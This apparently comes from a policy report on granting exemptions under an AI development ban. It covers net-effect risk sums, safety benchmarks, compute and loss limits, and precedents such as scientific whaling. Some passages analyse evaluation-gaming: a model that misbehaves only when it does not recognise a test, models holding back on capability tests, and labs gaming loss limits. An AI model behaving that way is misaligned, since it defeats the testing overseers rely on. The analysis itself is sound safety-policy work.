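The net-effect test is closest to the policy that Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues built on Bostrom's idea of differential technological development. They propose using "risk-reducing interactions between technologies by affecting their relative timing". They define a risk-increasing technology as one that does insidious harm or could cause a catastrophe. Safety technologies, defensive technologies and substitutes can each reduce that risk, so a government has to consider a portfolio of technologies together. For example, an interpretability tool does nothing for safety in a world without AI, and it is much less useful if it arrives after the dangerous model.

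For a single exemption, the same idea can take the form of a sum:

*change in risk = the project's own hazard + spillover − protection gained*

Each term is a change in the chance of catastrophe over the same period, in percentage points. The baseline is what would happen if the regulator refused the exemption. A negative total means the exemption makes the world safer.

The project's own hazard is the chance that the project itself causes the catastrophe, for instance because its researchers lose control of a model.

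Spillover is the extra risk the project creates by helping banned work. It includes cases where someone trains a permitted model further and turns it into a prohibited one. Forethought's *International AI projects should promote differential AI development* raises this as one of the main difficulties with its own narrow ban. The regulator can count a stolen model as hazard or as spillover, but not both.

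Protection gained is how much the project reduces risk elsewhere. A discovery protects people only if somebody uses it. Sandberg recounts that American nuclear weapons began to get electronic locks in the 1960s, but the military resented them and may have deliberately set the codes to all zeros. There must also be a danger for the discovery to reduce. If a ban were permanent and nobody broke it, research on controlling the banned systems would provide no protection.

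Work outside safety research can also protect people. Forethought wants governments to encourage AI for forecasting, policy analysis and negotiating agreements, because these tools would help people cope with rapid change. It would accept slightly more risk from dangerous capabilities to get more benefit from the helpful ones. Under the net-effect test, this is worthwhile only if the helpful tools lower the chance of catastrophe by more than the dangerous capabilities raise it, regardless of any gains in prosperity or convenience.

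### Three projects take the tests

Suppose a government expects its ban to last ten years and calculates risk over twenty, to include the decade after the ban ends. It receives three applications. An interpretability team wants to examine a powerful model that the ban would otherwise forbid it to possess. The drug company wants to train its narrow model. A laboratory wants to build general AI with a new design, which it says has a 3 percent chance of causing a catastrophe, compared with 10 percent for its rivals' designs.

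The numbers in the table are illustrative and come from no study. They are percentage points, and the absolute limit is 0.1.

| Project | Own hazard | Spillover | Protection gained | Change in risk | Absolute test | Comparative test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretability study | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.25 | −0.20 | Passes | Fails if a smaller model would do |
| Drug model | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0 | +0.03 | Passes | Passes against general AI that designs drugs |
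| Safer laboratory, ban holds | 3 | 0 | 0 | +3 | Fails | Passes |
| Safer laboratory, ban leaks, all rivals give up | 3 | 0.5 | 6 | −2.5 | Fails | Passes |
| Safer laboratory, ban leaks, half the rivals give up | 3 | 0.5 | 3 | +0.5 | Fails | Passes |

The interpretability study makes the world safer on these figures, mainly because developers can use its findings once the ban ends. The net benefit disappears if the protection is 0.05 points instead of 0.25. The comparative test is a poor fit because the study produces knowledge rather than a capability. The nearest equivalent is to compare the study with another way of learning the same thing. If the team could learn as much from a small model at a tenth of the hazard, the regulator should tell it to use the small model.

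The drug model is very safe but fails the net-effect test, because curing people does not lower the chance of a catastrophe. A ban that exempted only projects that reduce total risk would forbid a useful medical tool to avoid 0.03 points of risk. The company might reply that its model is a substitute in Sandbrink and colleagues' sense. Forethought argues that countries with access to many advanced AI capabilities would have less incentive to build up AI industries of their own, and drug companies with a good narrow tool might likewise have less reason to break the ban with a general one. If that effect reduced risk by 0.05 points, the model would lower total risk by 0.02 points. But it would be odd to make a cancer drug depend on such a speculative figure when the legislature could accept a very small risk in return for the medicine.

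The figures for the drug model may have some evidence behind them. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) estimates how much AI adds to a misuse risk by starting from historical rates of similar events without language models. Analysts could do this with poisonings and chemical attacks. The method has no such baseline for loss-of-control scenarios, so the laboratory's 3 percent would rest much more on judgment.

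### The rivals who are not there

The laboratory easily passes the comparative test, because its 3 percent risk is less than a third of its rivals' 10 percent, and it might tell the regulator that its design removes seven percentage points of risk. But as long as the ban works, those rivals are building nothing, so refusing the exemption leaves the risk from general AI at zero, and granting it raises the risk to 3 percent.

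A comment on the LessWrong post *marginal risk is bs* illustrates how much this matters, using deliberately grim numbers. In its example, each developer has an 80 percent chance of building a superintelligence and, if it does, a 10 percent chance of aligning it well enough that it doesn't kill everyone. The first system built decides the outcome. The chance of doom is 89.28 percent with three developers and 86.4 percent with two, so the third adds less than three percentage points. But with a single developer, the chance is already 72 percent. Most of the risk comes from going from no developers to one, which is what an exemption does under a working ban.

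No large ban can be enforced perfectly, so the laboratory can argue that exempting it would reduce the risk from violations. Suppose there is a 60 percent chance that some rival will break the ban and build general AI, with a 10 percent chance of catastrophe if it does. The baseline risk is then 6 percentage points. An exempt laboratory might make every such rival give up, perhaps because they can buy its system or because its AI helps inspectors find them. That would remove the 6 points of risk but add 3 points of hazard and 0.5 of spillover, so the exemption would lower total risk by 2.5 points. If it stopped only half of the rivals' efforts, total risk would rise.

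In general, the laboratory has to prevent 3.5 points of catastrophe to break even. Since each rival system carries a 10 percent risk, it must cut the chance that a rival builds one by at least 35 percentage points. If that chance is less than 35 percent to begin with, no amount of good behaviour by the laboratory can justify the exemption. (Simply adding the terms slightly overstates the totals, because two catastrophes could happen in the same future, but this hardly matters here.)

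A leaky ban can still do a lot of good. In *Notes on Differential Technological Development*, Nielsen (2024) compares such bans to the locks on his house, which are worth having even though they would not stop a determined burglar. In the example above, the ban leaves a 40 percent chance that no rival builds anything. The laboratory will naturally want to describe the ban as a failure, but it is using the wrong baseline if it treats the first violation as proof that everyone will soon be building general AI.

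Applicants can also change the baseline by making threats. A laboratory might say that if the regulator refuses, it will build the same system with fewer precautions in a country outside the ban. If this is true, refusal no longer avoids the hazard, and the exemption looks much safer by comparison. But a regulator that gives in encourages other applicants to make the same threat. Weak enforcement has a similar effect, because exemptions look more justified when more of the banned research happens anyway.

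Other countries may react to the exemption itself. *Safety Not Guaranteed* models a race in which a state that is behind holds back from using a risky technology unless it catches up with the leader, provided that the competitors are only moderately adversarial or the state that is behind is not very capable. Spillover could therefore make a rival's work cheaper and, by helping it catch up, remove its reason for waiting. Other states may also abandon the ban because they suspect that the exempt laboratory is a national project. The regulator would have to subtract the harm caused by these reactions from the protection gained, and the result might be negative.

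### Can anyone predict the effects?

The net-effect test works only if people can tell which technologies reduce risk. Nielsen, a researcher at the Astera Institute, doubts that they can do this reliably in advance. He gives five cases where well-informed people disagree: nuclear forces that can retaliate after an attack, missile shields, brain-computer interfaces, vaccines and geoengineering. Some people have told him that brain-computer interfaces are obviously defensive because they would help humans keep up with AI. Others consider them obviously offensive, and a company or government could plausibly use them to influence people's minds.

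The missile shield is the closest parallel to safety research. A country with a good shield has less to fear from retaliation, so it may become more willing to attack first, even though the shield looks defensive. Similarly, a method that catches most deceptive models could lead a government to end its ban too early. The research would make any given model safer, but the overall risk could stay the same or rise.

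Nielsen has also argued that some alignment work has plausibly sped up the arrival of superintelligence. He agrees with the AI companies that they need better systems to make progress on alignment, but thinks building these systems is likely to be destabilising because it will also lead to much more capable systems that are not aligned. This is a serious objection to the safer laboratory, whose 3 percent figure may be accurate for its own system but leave out most of the danger.

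His doubts are weaker for existing technologies. He accepts that it is often reasonably clear whether these raise or lower risk, and gives flame-retardant building materials and safer aircraft as examples. He thinks the long-run effects of new technologies are hard to foresee. Sandbrink and colleagues present their approach only as one way to find policy options, which then need wider assessment. In a later version, *Risk-sensitive innovation* (2024), they conclude that it is only sometimes possible to anticipate a technology's effects.

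Sandberg gives a good example of failed prediction. In the 1960s, Soviet military censors let Pyotr Ufimtsev publish his work on surfaces that do not reflect radar because they saw no military value in it. American engineers translated his book and used it for the stealth bomber. But Sandberg thinks prediction is easier when the risk follows from a technology's defining features, when the technology improves in small steps, or when it spreads slowly. A model trained only on molecules meets the first condition fairly well, because its abilities depend on its purpose. General AI meets it poorly, and AI progress has not been slow.

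A regulator that exempts a named project for two years needs less foresight than one that declares all interpretability research safe forever. Nielsen recommends regular re-evaluation by independent people from varied backgrounds, which is much easier if each exemption expires and the applicant must reapply.

### What a statute would have to specify

The net-effect test is the right one for safety research, because the exemption exists only to promote protection. The test still needs a fixed limit on the project's own hazard. Otherwise, a team could justify an enormous risk by promising enormous protection, and the promised protection is the hardest part to check.

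Narrow applications should only have to stay under a fixed limit on combined hazard and spillover, and pass a comparison to make sure that no less dangerous design would do the job. They should not have to show that they make the world safer from AI. The drug model in the example adds 0.03 points, so it would qualify.

The comparative test is close to useless for judging a safer route to general AI while the ban holds. Such a project should have to meet a fixed limit and also pass the net-effect test against the ban as it actually works. A 3 percent chance over twenty years averages 0.15 percent a year. British regulators call a nuclear plant's risk of killing a member of the public unacceptable at a fifteenth of that level, and the harm here would be far greater than one death. Supporters of the laboratory would have to argue that the limit should not apply because the ban is failing. If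 it is failing that badly, the government should probably decide whether to repair or replace the ban before it considers one company's application.

The statute would have to define the catastrophe and the period over which risk is assessed, because a project can look safe over two years and dangerous over twenty. To set the baseline, it would have to specify whether the regulator should assume full compliance with the ban or estimate the actual chance of violations, and whether the regulator may consider an applicant's threat to move abroad. It should also specify whether benefits such as new medicines can outweigh a small increase in risk. Koessler and colleagues regard this as one of the value judgments behind any risk limit and consider regulators the most legitimate people to set limits.

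How the law treats uncertainty matters just as much. Suppose the interpretability study's protection could be anywhere from 0 to 0.5 points. At the midpoint, the study lowers total risk by 0.20 points, but at the bottom of the range, it raises total risk by 0.05. The study passes if the law goes by the best estimate but fails if the regulator must be confident that risk will fall.

Finally, the law needs a cap on the combined risk of all exemptions, since many small risks add up. With a cap of 0.5 percentage points, the regulator could approve at most five projects that each run the full 0.1 percent risk, and a sixth would have to wait for another to finish or become safer.

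## Can differential safety be measured?

The percentage points in the examples above are illustrative, and a regulator deciding on a real application would need actual estimates. Nobody can measure the chance of an AI catastrophe directly, so researchers measure things that may be related to it, such as models' test scores, training compute and behavior in staged situations. Where these measurements aren't enough, a regulator has to ask experts for their judgment.

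### Capability side effects

Safety research often makes models more capable. A method that gets a model to follow instructions more faithfully makes it less likely to do something its user didn't want, but also makes it a better product. In *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022) warned that naive attempts to improve safety can backfire in this way. They asked researchers to improve the balance between safety and general capabilities by pursuing work with few *capability side effects*, or gains in general ability that accompany a safety result. They also wrote a checklist researchers can use to analyse their own papers.

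These side effects count as spillover in the net-effect sum, because a developer who is breaking the ban can use anything that makes models more capable. But a project without side effects is not necessarily useful. Hendrycks and Mazeika also warn against requiring every project to show a direct link to a particular failure, since accidents in complex systems have many indirect causes. Their example is anomaly detection, which helps operators notice unusual behaviour early. It probably prevents some disasters, but its inventors can't say in advance which ones.

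A checklist depends on the researcher's own judgment, and a researcher applying for an exemption has a reason to judge generously. Two years later, Hendrycks and others tried to replace this judgment with measurement.

### The safetywashing study

In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) asked whether popular safety benchmarks measure anything other than capability. If they don't, a company can train a bigger model and advertise its higher safety scores as progress on safety, which is the practice the title refers to.

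Ren and colleagues collected scores on twelve capability benchmarks, covering subjects such as mathematics, medicine and common sense, for 27 base models and 26 chat models. A base model has only learned to predict text, while a chat model has had further training to follow instructions. They then used principal component analysis to find the weighted combination of scores on which the models differ most. This combination accounted for 71 percent of the variation among chat models, so they used it as each model's capability score.

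Next, they ranked the chat models by capability and by each safety benchmark, and calculated the correlation between the capability ranking and each safety ranking. A correlation of 1 means the more capable model is always safer, −1 means it is always less safe, and 0 means there is no overall tendency either way. For comparison, the capability benchmarks had an average correlation of 0.68 with one another. Ren and colleagues treated anything below 0.4 as low.

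| What a higher score means | Benchmark or metric | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| Understands long texts (used in research on supervising AI) | QuALITY | 0.89 |
| Recognises everyday moral considerations | ETHICS | 0.82 |
| Avoids common misconceptions | TruthfulQA | 0.81 |
| Gives answers that people tend to prefer | MT-Bench | 0.79 |
| Treats groups alike in decisions | Discrim-Eval | 0.33 |
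| Has confidence that matches its accuracy | RMS calibration error | 0.20 |
| Resists jailbreaks written by people | Human Jailbreaks | −0.31 |
| Does not simply repeat the user's opinion | Sycophancy | −0.67 |
| Lacks knowledge useful for biological weapons | WMDP | −0.88 |

Scores on around half of the safety benchmarks correlated strongly with capability. More capable models scored higher on tests of ethical knowledge, but they also told users what they wanted to hear more often and scored much higher on tests of knowledge that could help someone make a weapon.

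Two metrics for the same safety property can differ greatly in how closely they correlate with capability. A weather forecaster is well calibrated if it rains on 70 percent of the days for which she forecasts a 70 percent chance of rain, and researchers can check a language model's confidence in the same way. RMS calibration error, one metric for this, had a correlation of 0.20 with accuracy. The Brier score had a correlation of 0.96, because it combines calibration error with a second term that shrinks as the model gets more answers right. A regulator who used the Brier score to compare models would mostly be measuring capability.

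The study compares existing models, so it does not give a regulator a way to test what an individual project would change. Resistance to jailbreaks does not usually rise with capability, but a particular method could still improve both. Ren and colleagues point out that a low correlation does not prove that a benchmark measures anything important. They also left out transparency, anomaly detection and hidden backdoors because these areas had no well-established benchmarks. Their results therefore do not cover the interpretability study in the earlier example.

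Their advice on choosing projects also assumes that capability will keep growing. They say safety researchers may do better to work on something else if bigger models will solve a problem anyway. Under a ban on bigger models, nobody can count on that improvement, so some of the work they consider redundant might be worth doing.

### Do the correlations hold up?

Researchers have since repeated this kind of analysis on newer models. *PropensityBench* (2025) measures how inclined models are to use dangerous capabilities in areas such as cybersecurity and self-replication. Its safety scores correlated only weakly (about 0.10) with a popular measure of general ability. By this measure, conduct is largely unrelated to capability, which is encouraging for efforts to measure them separately.

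*Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026) shows how much such a result can depend on the sample. In the first 21 models, capability correlated at −0.45 with results on a misalignment test. The correlation was 0.07 in 19 further models and −0.16 in all 40. Among models from the same company, the correlations varied in sign and averaged close to zero. A list of benchmarks that are independent of capability could therefore go out of date within a few model releases, so a legislature shouldn't write one into a statute.

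Safety benchmarks often disagree with one another, which is a more serious problem. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) grouped 56 benchmarks by the concept they were supposed to measure. Benchmarks for the same capability ranked models similarly, but those for refusal, bias and the detection of unsafe content often did not, and many pairs had correlations near or below zero. A method that improves a model's score on one refusal benchmark may therefore leave its score on another unchanged, or even make it worse. As with baselines, the regulator shouldn't let the applicant choose the benchmark.

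Refusal is also a poor definition of safety. A model that refuses every request gets a perfect score, and so might one too damaged by a safety method to give a useful answer. In *Safety, or Just Capability?*, 11 of the 22 models given a simple jailbreak test refused everything, so the test could not distinguish between them. *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (2026) notes that researchers are starting to count helpfulness as part of a safe answer, for instance when a model explains why it can't do what the user asked.

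### The same model, before and after

For a single project, the most useful comparison is between two versions of the same model, one with the new safety method and one without. Ren and colleagues considered this approach but thought researchers would abandon it under pressure to report better scores. A regulator could require the comparison as a condition of the exemption.

*ReSI* (2026), which presents a method for making models harder to misuse, reports results of this kind for four models. Two, from Qwen and DeepSeek, became slightly more willing to answer harmless questions, while the other two became slightly less willing. On MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, three models' scores changed by between −0.9 and +2.3 percentage points, and the fourth's fell by more than 0.9 points. All four got slightly worse at following instructions. These figures suggest that the method has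 small side effects on capabilities, though each comes from a single run and some of the changes may be noise.

Most researchers run these checks to show that a safety method hasn't made the model worse, but a regulator also needs to know whether it has made the model better. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026) tested AI systems on ten known alignment problems, which is a small-scale version of the automated alignment research that Carlsmith wants a ban to permit. It checked for lost capability only in mathematics, college-level knowledge and instruction-following, so it would not have detected an improvement in hacking, for example.

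A method can also leave a model's scores unchanged and still help people who are breaking the ban, for instance by halving the compute needed to train the next model. To detect this, the regulator would have to train models with and without the method and compare the compute they need. The results might not carry over to larger models. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson 2026) gives a made-up example of a technique that improves efficiency by a factor of 1.1 in a run of 10²⁰ FLOP and by a factor of 4 at 10²⁵. A regulator who tested it only on a small model would greatly underestimate how much it could help people train larger ones.

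### Counting operations

Training compute is much easier to measure. For a typical language model, researchers estimate it by multiplying six by the number of parameters (the model's adjustable values) and the number of tokens (the pieces of text it trains on). A model with 70 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens needs about 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Inspectors can check the developer's figure against the number of chips used and the hours they ran.

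The count shows how much computing the developer used, but the same amount produces a more capable model every year. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimated how fast this happens. They first combined 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks into a single capability scale. Then they fitted the equation

*C = k* log *F + b*

where *C* is a model's capability, *F* is its training compute and *k* is the benefit of extra compute. The term *b* stands for the quality of the training methods. By comparing models of different sizes that Meta had trained in the same way, they estimated *k* at 0.168. Among the leading models, *b* rose by 0.297 a year. The compute needed for a fixed level of capability therefore fell by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about six, each year.

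At that rate, a result that needs 10²⁶ FLOP today would need 10²⁴ after log 100 / log 6 ≈ 2.6 years. The two thresholds in the draft treaty also differ by a factor of 100. The estimate is very uncertain, however, and Ho and colleagues give a range from no improvement to a factor of 50.

| Yearly fall in compute needed | Time for 10²⁶ FLOP to become 10²⁴ |
|---|---|
| None (bottom of the range) | Never |
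| 3 times (the estimate Scher and colleagues cite) | 4.2 years |
| 6 times (central estimate) | 2.6 years |
| 9 times (counting only the most efficient models) | 2.1 years |
| 50 times (top of the range) | 1.2 years |

Much of the uncertainty comes from *k*, an estimate based on only three families of Meta's Llama models. One family implied a much faster rate than the other two, and Ho and colleagues don't know why. If techniques help less in small runs, as in Davidson's example, people working under a low limit would also progress more slowly than the central estimate suggests.

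Suppose the deception study needs 10²⁶ FLOP today. That is far above the treaty's upper limit, so the study would need an exemption. If methods kept improving sixfold a year, then in under three years the researchers could train an equally capable model at the limit with ordinary approval, and so could a company that wanted to sell one. The treaty's restrictions on research are meant to slow this improvement, but they would have to work very well to keep a fixed limit effective for decades.

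In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), writes that recent growth in capabilities has come mainly from better algorithms. Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with less than 10²⁶ FLOP, including some that advanced the frontier. According to a Chinese report on the disclosure, 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), Anthropic's chief architect, Sam McCandlish, added that many used far less and that people often overestimate how much compute the models used. Aguirre's proposed cap of 10²⁷ FLOP would not have stopped any of these models.

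The LessWrong post *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) calls this very bad news for agreements that rely on monitoring compute. One argument for letting researchers publish better algorithms is that only a few monitored data centres are large enough to use them. That argument weakens as dangerous models need less compute, and an exempt project's publications become more helpful to someone with an unmonitored cluster. LessWrong user Vladimir Nesov replied that the disclosure covers most of the year's models, so the strongest may still have used more than 10²⁶.

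Kaplan considers compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research, because researchers need it for experiments as well as final training runs. A cap on an exempt laboratory's total compute would therefore slow its capability research, even if a cap on each run did not.

### Measuring how well a model predicts

One alternative is to measure the model itself. Language models begin by learning to predict text, and *pretraining loss* measures how badly they do this on text they haven't seen. Researchers often convert it to *perplexity*. A model with a perplexity of 8 is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing between eight equally likely continuations. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed this as a shared measure for AI developers. Pachocki wants them to agree on limits based on loss and other measurements, and not to cross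 those limits until they are better at understanding and monitoring AI behaviour.

Loss falls when methods improve, even if compute stays the same, so a limit on loss wouldn't weaken as quickly as a limit on FLOP. Loss can also show a change in the pace of progress. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) calculated from OpenAI's figures that the log-perplexity of its models had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 to 2025.

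Kaplan replied that loss misses the effects of reinforcement learning, the second stage of training, in which developers reward a model for solving problems and behaving well. Lorica (2026) notes in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on a combined measure of capability. According to 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应* (2026), Kaplan also pointed to GPT-4.5, which had a lower loss than o3 but scored only 137. A limit on loss would have blocked GPT-4.5 before it blocked the more capable o3.

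Kaplan also expects companies to respond to such a limit by doing more reinforcement learning, which he thinks is more likely to produce misaligned models. Anthropic has evidence that flaws in some of its reinforcement learning exercises contributed to recent incidents. Measuring the wrong stage of training could therefore make AI development more dangerous.

Companies could also cheat. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, imagine a model that never produces the letter Z. Its perplexity would be infinite, because it assigns zero probability to text that does occur, yet it could be extremely capable. Auditors would notice this, but a company might have innocent reasons for subtler changes, such as a new way of dividing text into tokens. Larsen and colleagues would still welcome a limit on loss. They mainly worry that companies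 would keep discovering better training methods without using them, and that these methods could leak or cause a sudden jump in capabilities when the limit ended. An exempt laboratory could also accumulate unused methods, and its loss figures would not reveal them.

For an exemption, loss might work better as a warning sign than as a limit. If the drug company says its model has learned only about molecules, an inspector can measure how well the model predicts ordinary prose and computer code. If it predicts them well, it has learned more than the company described in its application.

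Combined capability scores, like the one Kaplan uses, cover both stages of training but still can't be converted into risk. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that AI capability has no scale with equal steps, unlike temperature in degrees Celsius. A two-point gain as a side effect of safety research might be trivial for a weak model but enough to let a stronger one carry out a cyberattack alone.

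### What a model can do, and what it does

Tests of dangerous capabilities measure something closer to the harm. For biological weapons, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes an experiment in which novices attempt a simulation of the key steps, some with a model's help and some without. The difference between the two groups' success rates is an estimate of how much the model would help a criminal.

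If testers try hard to get the best out of a model and it still doesn't help novices with a dangerous task, the model itself probably poses little danger from that kind of misuse. But weak results can also mean that the testers didn't know how to use the model well, or that it held back. A high score is harder to interpret because it shows that the model could help, but not whether anyone would use it that way or get past its safeguards.

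The strongest models are also becoming too capable for existing tests to measure well. METR estimated that Claude Mythos Preview could handle tasks of at least 16 hours. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, METR said this was at the upper end of what it could measure without new tasks. METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) reported that the capabilities most relevant to AI research were getting harder to measure. Several of the proposed bans depend on whether a model can automate AI research, so this is a problem for enforcing them as well as for granting exemptions.

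Access to a company's internal data helps but doesn't remove the uncertainty. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic showed METR confidential evidence of how much AI was speeding up its research. Much of it had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations remained very unsure how to combine it. For the public version, Anthropic also removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, because it might have helped other developers. An exempt project that had to prove its case in public would face the same difficulty, since publishing its evidence could also help other developers.

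Tests of conduct examine what a model does when it has the opportunity to cause harm. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) explains that good conduct is harder to prove than capability, because one success proves that a model can write a computer virus, but no number of refusals proves that it never will. If a model behaves well in 3,000 independent trials, testers can be 95 percent confident that it fails less than about once in 1,000 similar situations. To show with the same confidence that it fails less than once in a million, they need three million trials without a failure. A powerful model running continuously may meet that many situations in a short time, and some of them will be unlike anything in the test.

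This arithmetic also assumes that the model behaves the same way when nobody is testing it. Suppose a model misbehaves in 10 percent of cases when it thinks a situation is real, and never when it recognises a test. If it recognises 95 percent of the tests, the testers will see it misbehave in only 0.5 percent of them, a twentieth of the true rate. A safety method that taught the model to recognise the remaining tests would reduce the measured rate to zero without making the model safer. Testers can make their scenarios more realistic, or look inside the model for signs that it has recognised a test, but a more capable model is likely to notice subtler clues. The deception study is valuable partly because it might show how large this error is.

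### Asking experts

Where regulators can't get an answer from tests, they can ask experts. The simplest way is a survey in which each expert answers the same question once. In the Delphi method, which is more careful, experts write down their estimates separately, read one another's anonymous reasons, and then revise their estimates. Analysts can also divide the route to a catastrophe into steps and ask the relevant specialists about each one. For example, a biologist could estimate how hard a pathogen is to make, and a security specialist could estimate how easily someone could steal the model.

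The answers vary widely whatever the method. Scher and colleagues cite a 2023 survey in which 38 percent of respondents at top AI conferences gave at least a 10 percent chance that AI able to outperform humans at every task would lead to an extremely bad outcome, such as extinction, which means most put it lower. Yoshua Bengio said 20 percent that year, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has said 10 to 25 percent. They weren't all answering the same question, since Amodei meant something going catastrophically wrong "on the scale of human civilization", which need not mean extinction. No one can check their record, as one can a weather forecaster's, because the event has never happened.

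These disagreements are far larger than the effect of most exemptions. In the earlier example, the interpretability study lowered total risk by 0.2 percentage points. Experts who disagree about total risk by ten or twenty points may seem unlikely to help much in estimating so small a change.

The experts may do better if the regulator asks them about the project's effects instead of the overall level of risk. Suppose they agree that the study has a 20 percent chance of producing a useful method, that developers would then have a 50 percent chance of adopting it, and that the method would remove a quarter of the remaining risk if adopted. Multiplying these figures gives an expected reduction of 2.5 percent of the remaining risk, whatever its size. An expert who expects a risk of 10 percentage points after the ban ends would put the protection at 0.25 points. Subtracting 0.01 points of hazard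 and 0.04 of spillover leaves a net reduction of 0.20 points, as before. An expert who expects a risk of only 1 point would put the protection at 0.025 points, so with the same hazard and spillover, the study would raise total risk by 0.025 points.

But someone who considers AI ten times less dangerous would probably think the same of the study's own model and of any methods that leak from it. Dividing all three terms by ten still gives a reduction, of 0.02 points. The experts can therefore disagree about how dangerous AI is and still agree that the study is worth allowing, if they agree that it helps careful developers more than it helps people breaking the ban. A regulator should ask them directly whether it does. They may well disagree about that too, but their answers would bear on the decision.

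### Which terms can a regulator estimate now?

A regulator can estimate a project's own hazard reasonably well if its model is weak or narrow. The drug model is a good candidate because testers can check what information it can provide about poisons and whether it has learned anything outside chemistry. For a model strong enough to be dangerous, behavioral tests can't yet show that the hazard is below a limit as low as 0.1 percent, so the estimate would depend mainly on how securely the researchers contain the model.

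Spillover can be partly measured once a safety method exists, because researchers can apply the method to a model and see whether the model becomes more capable or cheaper to train. They can't do this when they first apply for an exemption, because they haven't invented the method yet, so these measurements are more useful for deciding whether to renew an exemption or allow publication. How much a leak would help people who break the ban is much harder to estimate. The regulator also could not expect to see the effect afterwards in the progress of the whole field, because one project's contribution would usually be far too small to detect. In simulations by Ho and colleagues, even a doubling in the pace of AI progress took two to three months to detect under realistic conditions, and their method raised a false alarm in 38 percent of cases where nothing had changed.

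Protection is the hardest term to estimate. Researchers can count the alignment failures that a method fixes, but those fixes may not survive further training, which *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* did not test. Nobody knows how much a given amount of safety research reduces the chance of a catastrophe. The benefit also depends on whether developers use the results and on how the ban ends, and researchers can't learn either by testing a model.

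A project's hazard and spillover are therefore easier to measure than the protection it offers. A regulator who accepts only measured effects will find some hazard, some spillover and no protection, and will have to refuse almost all safety research, however good it is, while one who accepts promises of protection will have trouble refusing anybody. In practice, a regulator could set firm limits on measurable hazard and spillover, and use expert judgment of protection mainly to rank the projects within those limits. Experts can more easily judge which of two studies is more likely to reduce risk than estimate the reduction in percentage points.

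## How have exemptions for peaceful or scientific purposes worked in treaties?

When governments can't measure how dangerous an activity is, they often regulate it by its purpose. The EU AI Act, for example, exempts models developed and used only for scientific research. Treaties on whaling, weapons and nuclear technology have contained similar purpose tests for decades, so there is a record of what people did under them.

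### Whaling for science

In 1982, the International Whaling Commission adopted a moratorium on commercial whaling. Japan was not bound at first because it objected, but it withdrew its objection in 1986. The next season, it began a research programme called JARPA, which killed more than 6,700 Antarctic minke whales over 18 years. These figures come from the summary of the International Court of Justice's 2014 judgment in *Whaling in the Antarctic*, which ended JARPA's successor.

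Japan relied on Article VIII of the 1946 whaling convention, which lets any member government give its nationals a special permit to kill whales "for purposes of scientific research", in whatever numbers that government "thinks fit". The International Whaling Commission's Scientific Committee can comment on a proposed permit but cannot block it, so Japan's government decided whether Japanese whaling was science. Permit holders may also sell the meat.

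In November 2005, Japan started a larger programme, JARPA II, before the Scientific Committee had finished reviewing the first one. Its stated aims were to monitor the Antarctic ecosystem, model competition among whale species, track changes in the structure of whale stocks and improve the management of minke whales. The whalers planned to kill about 850 minke whales, 50 fin whales and 50 humpbacks each year, with no end date.

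Australia took Japan to court in 2010 and proposed four criteria for scientific research: achievable objectives that matter for conservation, appropriate methods (killing whales only if nothing else would work), peer review, and no harm to whale stocks. The court replied that these criteria describe good research, and that work can fall short of them and still count as research. It did not offer its own definition. It also declined to investigate what Japanese officials privately wanted, because governments often have several motives for the same policy.

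Instead, the court asked whether the programme involved scientific research at all and, if so, whether its design and conduct were reasonable in relation to its stated aims. JARPA II easily passed the first part of this test, but it failed the second on the details:

- The target for minke whales was about twice JARPA's, although the two programmes had similar aims, and Japan could not explain the increase.
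- By Japan's own calculations, 50 fin whales and 50 humpbacks a year were too few to give the results it wanted.
- The court found no evidence that Japan had studied whether biopsies, satellite tags and other non-lethal methods could replace some of the killing.
- The whalers caught 853 minke whales in the first season but only 103 in 2012–13. They killed 18 fin whales in seven seasons and no humpbacks. Japan never changed its targets, yet maintained that the smaller catch could still produce meaningful results, which suggested that the targets were too high.
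- After killing about 3,600 minke whales, the programme could point to two peer-reviewed papers, neither of them about its stated aims.

The judges found, by twelve votes to four, that the permits were not for purposes of scientific research. They ordered Japan to revoke them and to grant no more for JARPA II.

The court's method would suit an AI regulator because it does not require proof that anybody lied. Suppose a laboratory gets permission to train ten large models to study deception. It trains two, sells access to both and publishes nothing about deception. The regulator can compare the plan with the results and end the exemption, whatever the laboratory's managers intended.

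But the method worked slowly. The judgment came more than eight years after JARPA II began, and by then Japanese whalers had killed over 10,000 minke whales under the two programmes. The judges also found, by thirteen votes to three, that Japan had properly submitted its plans for review, which suggests that a duty to submit plans does little if the reviewers can't refuse them.

*International Court of Justice orders Japan to suspend its Antarctic whaling program* (UK Human Rights Blog, 2014) reported on the day of the ruling that Japan would comply. Japan did stop JARPA II, but in 2015 it started a new Antarctic programme with a target of 333 minke whales a year and withdrew its consent for the court to hear disputes about living resources of the sea. In 2019, it left the Commission, ended its Antarctic hunt and openly resumed commercial whaling in its own waters.

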